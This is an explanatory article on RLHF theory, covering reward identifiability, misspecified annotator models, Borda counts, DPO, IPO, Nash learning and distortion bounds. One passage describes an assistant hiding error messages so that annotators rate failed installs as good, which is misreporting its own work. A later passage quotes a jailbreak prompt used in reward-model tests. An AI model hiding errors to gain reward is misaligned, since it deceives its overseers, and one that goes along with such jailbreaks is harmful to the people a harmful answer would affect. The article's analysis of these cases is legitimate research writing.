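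Observing more choices would not identify the reward function. Suppose a developer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward of 1 for each of those actions and 0 for all others, combined with a rational planner, reproduces everything the person does. So does the negative of that reward with an anti-rational planner, which minimises reward. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce answers that are the opposite of what they want.

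The Bradley-Terry model allows the same reversal if β, the constant that sets how reliably annotators pick the better output, can be negative:

σ(β(r(A) − r(B))) = σ((−β)((−r(A)) − (−r(B)))).

If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, A could be 1 point better with β = 1, or 1 point worse with β = −1. Developers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they don't learn this from the comparisons.

Developers face milder versions of this problem, even though nobody thinks that annotators systematically choose what they like least. Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses with broken web links. Perhaps they didn't care whether the links worked, or perhaps they cared but didn't check. The labels are the same either way, but the annotators would want a chatbot to stop inventing links only if they cared whether the links worked.

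Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They also use regret, this time of a whole policy, to show how bad a wrong guess could be in the worst case. Whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, no one can rule that one out by observation alone.

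### Why the simplest pair is no better

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour.
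2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into one of the useless pairs, such as a reward of zero and a planner that does everything from habit. The useless pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair could be.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which takes more lines.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

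Suppose a program for someone's behaviour takes 1,000 lines. The habit pair might take 1,003 lines, the reasonable pair 1,200 and its reversal 1,202. Occam's razor would then favour the habit pair.

The third step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point to experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of such effects for each person and product. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier opinions.

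A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair takes a single symbol, but only if they already knew which pair was reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, and find that the habit pair still does well.

### What comparisons leave open when the model is right

RLHF avoids this problem by fixing the planner in advance. Even then, several reward functions may fit unlimited data. Statisticians call the reward function partially identifiable in that case. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible for many kinds of data.

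When people compare complete sequences and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry noise model, the main remaining ambiguity is how the total reward divides among the steps. Suppose an assistant writes a program and then tests it. Writing could earn 1 and testing 4, or writing 3 and testing 2. Potential shaping turns the first reward function into the second by assigning a value of 2 to having an untested program and 0 to the start and end of the task, then adding the change in value at each step to that step's reward. This doesn't affect the comparisons if all sequences share the same starting value and the same ending value, because every total then changes by the same amount.

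Comparisons of parts of sequences can remove even this ambiguity. If annotators could compare the writing step with nothing happening, they would prefer the writing step 73% of the time under the first function and 95% under the second. With every such comparison available, the data determine the reward for every step that can occur.

These results depend heavily on annotators making the right kind of mistakes. Suppose one reward function gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3, 1 and 0. An annotator who never made mistakes would always choose A over B and B over C under either function. But the two functions rank policies differently, because giving A and C equally often earns 1.5 on average, which is less than B's reward under the first function and more under the second. With Bradley-Terry noise, the annotators' choices show which function they have, because they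 choose B over C 88% of the time under the first and 73% under the second.

An annotator whose errors follow the logistic curve gives the developer more information than a perfectly accurate one, because the error rates reveal the relative distances between rewards as well as their ranking. If annotators chose wrongly on 5% of pairs regardless of the rewards, their choice rates would reveal only the ranking. Choices between gambles would reveal the relative distances even if annotators made no errors, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

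Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people produced the data. They may not be enough in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and demonstrations reveal only that its average reward is 2. X and Y could both be worth 2, or X could be worth 4 and Y nothing, or the reverse. If the action leads to X 90% of the time in the new environment, its average reward would be 2, 3.6 or 0.4 in those three cases.

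Comparisons of whole sequences don't have this problem, because annotators can see whether X or Y happened. But these comparisons provide no information about situations that could never arise in the original environment. If those situations arise later, the scores depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

### When the model of the human is wrong

People do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so developers also need to know how much an incorrect model matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which modelling errors are harmless when researchers infer rewards from behaviour. No error is harmless if researchers assume that people always act optimally. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is safer, because the inferred reward still identifies the best policies if people have some chance of taking every action and are most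 likely to take the best one.

But a reward function can identify the best policy and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose A, B and C are again worth 3, 2 and 0, and a person choosing among all three picks A 50% of the time, B 26% and C 24%. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer rewards of about 0.73, 0.08 and 0. A is still the best, but picking A or C with equal probability appears better than picking B, although it is actually worse. This matters because training doesn't always find the best policy. The Boltzmann model can have the wrong β and still get the whole ranking right, but any other error in how it describes people's choices can make the ranking wrong.

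The standard models also require researchers to know how much people discount future rewards and how their actions affect the environment. Skalse and Abate show that an error in either can change which policies seem best. These errors matter less when annotators compare a chatbot's complete responses, because the annotators don't have to plan ahead. The errors could matter for longer tasks, where people may judge unfinished work by regret, as in the delivery game.

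Those results show which errors are harmless, but not how much damage the others do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study that damage in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible, measured by squared distance, however small the error in the model of the human. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except at the precise angles that happen to be in the data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

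Their good news is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the assumed and actual behaviour.

The difference in behaviour is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c is larger when the probability of an action peaks more sharply as the reward changes. If a better model of the human halves the divergence, the limit halves too. But the result requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward increases, further increases never make it more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this requirement fails.

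They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers' estimate of the reward steadily improved as they changed their model of the player from a near-perfect one to one that imitated these people. This is encouraging, but the only unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position, and a reward model for a chatbot has to learn far more than one number.

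Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. If A is worth 0.01 and B is worth 0, swapping their values barely changes the reward function but reverses the ranking. Multiplying both values by 1,000 creates a much larger distance without changing the ranking. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of human behavior can lead to very large errors in the recovered reward.

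The two conclusions are compatible because one is about what can go wrong and the other is about what happens on average under favourable conditions. Neither paper measures how far real annotators' choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model or how that affects a chatbot.

Simulations suggest that knowing about a bias can matter more for inferring rewards than removing it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made the inferences much worse than the biases themselves did, and some biases helped when the researchers modelled them correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A researcher who assumes that they considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the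 distant one, or more.

### When annotators see only part of what happened

Annotators can also make mistakes because they lack information. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. If the assistant hides its error messages, a failed installation can look the same as one it never attempted. The annotator has to guess what happened, and the paper assumes that they value each log by averaging over the possibilities:

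value of a log = sum of (belief that a sequence happened × return of that sequence).

Standard RLHF treats the value annotators assign to a log as the true return, so it can reward the assistant for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if a developer knows exactly what annotators believe when they see each log, the comparisons determine the return function except for a constant and any change in the rewards that leaves the value of every log the same. They call those changes the ambiguity.

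In one example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used a command that hides errors. Suppose annotators think the two cases equally likely and value the log at 4. The values of the two cases must then average 4, so both could be worth 4, or success without the command could be worth 7 and success with it 1, or the reverse. A developer who learned the last of these reward functions would train the assistant to use the command, despite having modelled the annotators' beliefs perfectly.

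The ambiguity disappears when any change to the rewards, except adding the same constant to every return, would change the annotator's value for at least one log relative to another. Suppose an empty log is equally likely to mean that the assistant installed a package successfully or that it skipped the package, and annotators value the log at 3. Success could be worth 6 and skipping 0, or success 5 and skipping 1. If comparisons involving another log show that skipping is worth 1, success must be worth 5.

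Lang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an empty log has two possible meanings but the comparisons still determine the return function. The return must be a sum of rewards for individual states, so changing the reward for one state affects every sequence that contains it. In their example, every such change alters the value of at least one log.

When the comparisons leave no ambiguity about the return function, small errors in the developer's account of annotators' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return function. Lang and colleagues tested their approach on four simple cases with a simulated annotator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the return function ambiguous.

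This approach would be much harder to use with real annotators, because developers would need to know what each annotator believes about events that the annotator did not see, and those beliefs vary. Annotators also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only their expectations about the features that matter to them.

### Narrowing the possibilities

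Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge what others want all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them.

RLHF already assumes that annotators tend to choose what they consider better. This rules out annotators who consistently choose what they consider worse and those who choose only from habit. It doesn't settle whether annotators who chose responses with broken links didn't care about the links or just hadn't checked them. A developer could give them time to check every link and see whether they changed their minds. If they did, the developer could treat the earlier choices as mistakes, but only by assuming that better-informed choices are a better guide to what people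 want.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than either source alone, if each resolves something the other leaves open. They add that most sources seem to leave similar things open in a single environment, so collecting data from several environments may be more useful. Developers could also study people's biases in tasks where the rewards are known, then allow for the same biases elsewhere, but this again requires an assumption, that the biases carry over. Hong and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues (2019) found it difficult to learn biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks without prior knowledge.

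Evidence about how people make decisions could distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She decides to stay in. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. If researchers could see which calculation she made, they would know what she wanted. They would still have to work out what they were seeing, such as whether a brain signal represented her estimated chance of winning. But because such evidence is possible, the idea of a reward function isn't necessarily empty just because choices can't reveal it.

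Developers may not need to identify the function. If the same policy is best under every function that fits the data and the assumptions, they can train on any of them. This is the case when the functions differ only by an added constant or in how they divide a total among steps. It is not the case with the broken links, because the chatbot should check links under one explanation of the annotators' choices but has no reason to under the other.

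## What training learns when no single reward function exists

Training produces a reward function even if none fits the annotators' choices. In simplified settings, researchers have worked out what its scores reflect about the data instead, usually by assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score.

### The closest fit

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse recorded choices without assuming that scores lie behind them. They prove that the usual training loss finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the actual rates, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. When no reward function fits perfectly, the result is a compromise that favours the pairs people compared most often.

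They also describe data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly with no annotator at all. Suppose a developer takes every "chosen" answer from a strong language model and every "rejected" answer from a weak one. The strong model writes A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the weak model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A is then the chosen answer and B the rejected one in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of draws, and the reverse happens in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so A beats B in 75% of their comparisons. The reward function

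r(answer) = log(chance that the strong model writes it / chance that the weak model writes it)

gives A about 1.1 and B 0, which predicts exactly 75%, and it fits the other pairs just as well. This function describes the difference between two language models, and nobody's preferences.

### Counting wins

When people do make the comparisons, their choices can depend on hidden context, such as the adviser's teaching schedule in the earlier example. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) also include in this context who the annotator was, which standard they applied, and random errors of judgment. They prove that if the data contain every pair equally often, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average rate at which an output beats the others. The term comes from a voting rule.

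Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, all without mistakes. The table shows how often each output wins. Adding the rates gives the same order as averaging them.

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that annotators choose B over A 58% of the time, instead of the actual 40%.

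The result follows from a property of the best fit. For each output, the win rates that the model predicts must add up to the actual total. For B,

σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B) − r(C)) = 1.4.

If B's predicted and actual totals differed, a small change in r(B) would improve the fit. If B had a higher actual total than A but no higher reward, the model would predict that B does no better than A against C and wins at most half of its comparisons with A. B's predicted total would then be no higher than A's, which contradicts the actual totals.

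The ranking also depends on how often the developer collects each pair. If the data contain A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get the same reward. If they contain an even larger share of those comparisons, A ranks first, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the mix of pairs would not affect the ranking, given enough data.

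### What the count leaves out

B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Whether B is better on average depends on how much people care, and their rankings don't reveal that. Here are two populations that would make exactly the same choices:

| Population | Majority's values for A, B, C | Minority's values for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
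|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking of outputs by average value, no matter how many comparisons it receives. If annotators instead rated outputs on a common numerical scale, ordinary regression would recover the averages, but the annotators would all have to use the scale in the same way.

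Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. A Borda count scores an output by how many alternatives a person would rank below it, without measuring how strongly they prefer it, so it gives too little weight to the poorer students' much higher stakes. They point out that this can also be an advantage, since it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

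Annotators can exploit the count by misreporting their preferences. In the three-output example, suppose the majority pretend to prefer C to B. B then wins 40% of its comparisons with C instead of all of them, and its total falls from 1.4 to 0.8. C's total rises to 1.0, and A, the majority's favorite, comes first with 1.2. Few paid annotators are likely to coordinate like this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers might have a reason to.

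### A test for hidden context

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. One version gives a mean and a variance. The other divides the scale into fixed steps and gives a probability for each step. If people disagree about a response for reasons that the text does not explain, the model fits their choices better by widening that response's range. The test statistic is

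r² = variance of mean scores / (variance of mean scores + average variance within a response).

A value near 1 means that the text explains nearly all the variation in the scores, and a lower value suggests more hidden context.

They tried this on Anthropic's two sets of labels, for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they combined the sets, the reward model's input did not indicate which standard an annotator had used. They also tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The last column shows how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

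| Training labels | r² with mean and variance | r² with fixed steps | Harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined labels, so the test detected the missing standard without any information about it. But the two versions gave quite different values for the same labels, so a single r² means little without another to compare it with. The test also counts random errors as hidden context, so a low value could come from careless annotators as easily as from careful ones with different standards.

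The conversation usually shows which standard applies, but a jailbreak can hide it. One such prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which makes a harmful request look like an ordinary writing task.

The ranges can help with such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by a point near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that one standard favours and the other rejects. With the fixed-step version, the share of jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness did not change. With the other version, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points.

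### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant of RLHF, does not use a separate reward model, but its derivation still assumes a reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that preferences are "generated by some latent reward model".

1. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, with λ as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
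2. They use a known formula for the best policy. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r / λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. They turn the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(A) = λ log(new probability of A / starting probability of A) + a constant for the prompt.

4. They put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The constant cancels, because only the difference between two rewards matters, and the loss then contains nothing but the probabilities that the two models give to each response.

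For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write A and B. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the best policy writes A about 7.4 times as often as B. DPO uses the same relationship in reverse. When annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, DPO adjusts the language model until A is about 7.4 times as likely as B.

Rafailov and colleagues call the first term on the right the "implicit reward". In DPO, this reward measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response, so it differs from the implicit reward function that annotators are assumed to have in RLHF theory. One can calculate it for any pair of language models, including a model trained on preference labels chosen by coin flips. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is therefore a claim about the language model and gives no evidence about annotators.

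In principle, DPO can represent any reward function that ordinary RLHF can, so it has the same problem with hidden context. With no penalty, it too would favour B in the three-output example.

### Winning against a fixed opponent

Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective that starts from choice rates instead of rewards. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they wanted to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption in DPO. The policy writes one response, a fixed opponent writes another, and training maximises

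average of Ψ(chance that people prefer the policy's response) − λ × distance from the starting model.

The function Ψ sets how much a given chance of winning is worth. If Ψ is the logarithm of the odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, so the objective is the same as in RLHF. If Ψ leaves the chance unchanged, training maximises the win rate itself. Azar and colleagues call this version identity preference optimization (IPO).

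The choice of Ψ matters most when annotators nearly all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice rate of 100% implies an infinite difference in reward. DPO then keeps pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero, however strong the penalty. IPO instead trains towards a fixed gap, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, and its loss rises if the gap grows beyond that target. The table shows the ratio of response A's probability to response B's that each method would produce, when the two start out equally likely and λ = 0.5.

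| Annotators who choose A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.7 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.7 |

λ has a different meaning in each method, so how each column grows matters more than how the columns compare with each other. Datasets often have only one label per pair, which looks like 100% agreement even if half of all annotators would have chosen the other response. The language model will partly average out such labels across similar prompts, but DPO can still overfit to them.

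*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses depend only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so neither loss controls each probability separately. Training could make the chosen response ten times less likely and the rejected one twenty-seven times less likely, and the result would be close to IPO's ideal gap in the last row of the table. The lost probability would go to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator has seen.

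IPO also follows the Borda count. In the three-output example, an opponent that writes A, B and C equally often loses most often to B, so IPO without a penalty always gives B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that RLHF, DPO and IPO are equivalent when there is no penalty. Dropping the logistic curve is therefore not enough to change the answer, but changing the opponent can change it. Against an opponent that always writes B, the best reply is A, which wins 60% of the time.

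### Winning against every opponent

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) remove the need to choose an opponent. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would choose the first. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, such a policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

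In the three-output example, Nash learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model produces a model that always outputs A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so no alternative can beat it more than half the time. The minority therefore always get the output they like least, while the majority get their favourite.

When preferences form a cycle, every output usually loses to some other output. In the adviser's cycle of three meeting places, each place beats the next two-thirds of the time, so a policy that always suggests the library usually loses to one that always suggests the alumni centre. The Nash solution suggests each place a third of the time. Any single place then wins half the time against it, because it usually beats one of the three, usually loses to another, and ties with itself. RLHF gives all three places the same score, so training with a penalty would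 leave the starting model's suggestions unchanged, even if it always suggested the coffee shop.

Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to show that small changes in a population can have large effects on RLHF. Their population has three types of people, and each type has a firm preference about one pair of responses and chooses at random within every other pair.

| Share of the first, second and third type | RLHF without a penalty | Nash solution for responses 1, 2, 3 |
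|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Always gives response 1 | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | Always gives response 2 | 32%, 32%, 36% |

Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. It does prevent a difference of a few percentage points from causing most of the population to be ignored. But each person still gets a randomly chosen answer. A system that asked the adviser where she was teaching that day would serve her better.

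A penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model changes the solution. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also guarantees exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues train the language model against a blend of its current and starting versions. IPO approximates the same solution if the opponent is the language model itself, updated during training.

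A policy with a higher average reward can lose most comparisons to one with a lower average, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 1, and another gives a response with a reward of 20 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but the first wins about 66% of comparisons because the second usually gives the response with a reward of 0. If these were the only two policies available, RLHF would produce the second and Nash learning the first. Which result is better depends on whether the reward of 20 reflects how much people value the response or just how rarely they reject it.

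### What each method still assumes

Every method makes some assumptions, but Nash learning makes the fewest about where choices come from, since it works with any set of choice rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work instead assumes a fixed curve linking scores to choices, which often simplifies the proofs but makes preferences transitive by assumption.

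| Method | What training maximises without a penalty | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Reward | One score per response, with errors that follow the logistic curve |
| IPO | Win rate against a fixed opponent | The opponent is a suitable one, and every win counts equally |
| Nash learning | Win rate against the strongest rival | Each pair has a stable choice rate that does not depend on display order, and every win counts equally |

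All four methods treat a choice as evidence that the chosen response is better. If annotators prefer answers with broken links because they never click the links, a preference model will learn to predict that these answers will be preferred, just as a reward model learns to score them highly. Each method also has to generalise to responses that nobody compared.

### How much average value training can lose

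Gölz and colleagues measure how much average value can be lost when a method pools different people's choices. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same reliability constant β for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as well off on average.

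They first prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that, out of a hundred responses, 19% of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 81% of people value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the small group nearly always chooses the special response over another, while the large group chooses it about 39% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, people choose it about 50% of the time, so every pair of responses looks evenly matched. The special response is worth 0.19 on average and the others about 0.08, but no method can identify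 the special response from the choice rates.

Nash learning achieves the limit exactly, but RLHF does worse. Without a penalty, its distortion is above 2.34 in this case and could be as high as 5.5. With a penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose annotators mostly compare other responses with a very popular response C. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A a little and B at 0, but a tiny minority value only B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but the minority's votes can give B slightly more wins, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty prevents training from choosing C, and it chooses B instead, although A is worth far more on average.

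That example depends on annotators comparing a mix of responses very different from what the starting model writes. Developers often have annotators compare the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, so their exponential result may not apply to ordinary training. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' comparisons, fits a single Bradley-Terry model, so its top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that users value most on average.

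These bounds assume that each person has their own reward function. They measure what goes wrong when those functions differ, but they don't apply to a person who has none, because the average value would then be undefined.

### Different answers for different groups

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answers. If half of all users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B, any policy that treats all users the same has an average value of 0.5, while a system that knows which half a user belongs to can reach 1. Chatbots with user accounts often have this information in settings or saved memories.

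*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash approach to groups of users. A developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so a user might count as both a teenager and a beginner. The method learns one policy that depends on a user's groups. With enough data, no fixed policy wins noticeably more than half of its comparisons against the learned policy within any group. The method needs only one comparison per user, and the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups.

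Each group's worst-case distortion has the same upper limit as before. This limit is about 1.3 when β is 2 and approaches 1 as β gets smaller. A smaller β means less reliable annotators, whose choices reveal more about how much they care because their choice rates rise almost in proportion to the difference in value. A group's distortion also approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite response that the penalty allows.

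Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. This means the group's best single policy would have given its members 8% more value than the new method did and 28% more than Nash learning did. A second, exploratory test used language models' ratings of six answers to one question. Neither test used real people's comparisons of chatbot answers, so the gains there could be larger or smaller.

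### What more flexible models need

Using a model that can represent cycles, such as the General Preference Model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, has drawbacks. For ten responses, a Bradley-Terry model has to estimate nine differences in reward, while an unrestricted preference model has to estimate a preference rate for each of 45 pairs. With limited data, the unrestricted model may predict new choices worse, even if the preferences contain some cycles. It also doesn't give developers an overall score for sorting responses or finding the worst ones.

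Even if developers knew exactly how often people chose each response in every pair, they could not tell what kinds of people were in the data. Suppose half of a population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports the general result that developers need rankings of at least three responses to identify different types of annotator. Collecting such rankings might therefore help more than fitting a more flexible model to pairs.

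### When one function is good enough

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a "local approximation" to a complex process, useful because its loss is simple. The approximation does little harm when one response is clearly the most popular. If the data contain all pairs equally often, a response that beats each of two rivals more than two-thirds of the time always gets the highest reward. With ten responses, it must beat each rival more than 90% of the time to guarantee this, though a lower rate is often enough. A typical factual question has one answer that nearly everyone prefers, and RLHF, IPO and Nash learning would all train a model to give that answer.

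Disagreement also does little harm if it affects all responses alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each response's value, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Tiredness and momentary lapses may come close to meeting this condition, but a user's income does not, because it changes the value of advice about grants far more than the value of advice about essays. Developers can reduce problems like the one with income by putting the relevant facts in the prompt or having the chatbot ask for them. Less of the context is hidden if annotators judge by a shared norm for a good assistant instead of their own tastes.

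Cycles like the one from the accuracy-threshold rule also do little harm when the responses are about equally good. Nobody has measured how common cycles are among ordinary chatbot answers, so the total harm from ignoring them is unknown.

A developer can look for serious errors by having many people label the same pairs and comparing the results with the reward model's predictions. In the three-output example, the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A. If a hundred people labeled that pair, about 40% would choose B, which would reveal the mistake. A single label would favor B 40% of the time, and the model would then appear to be right.
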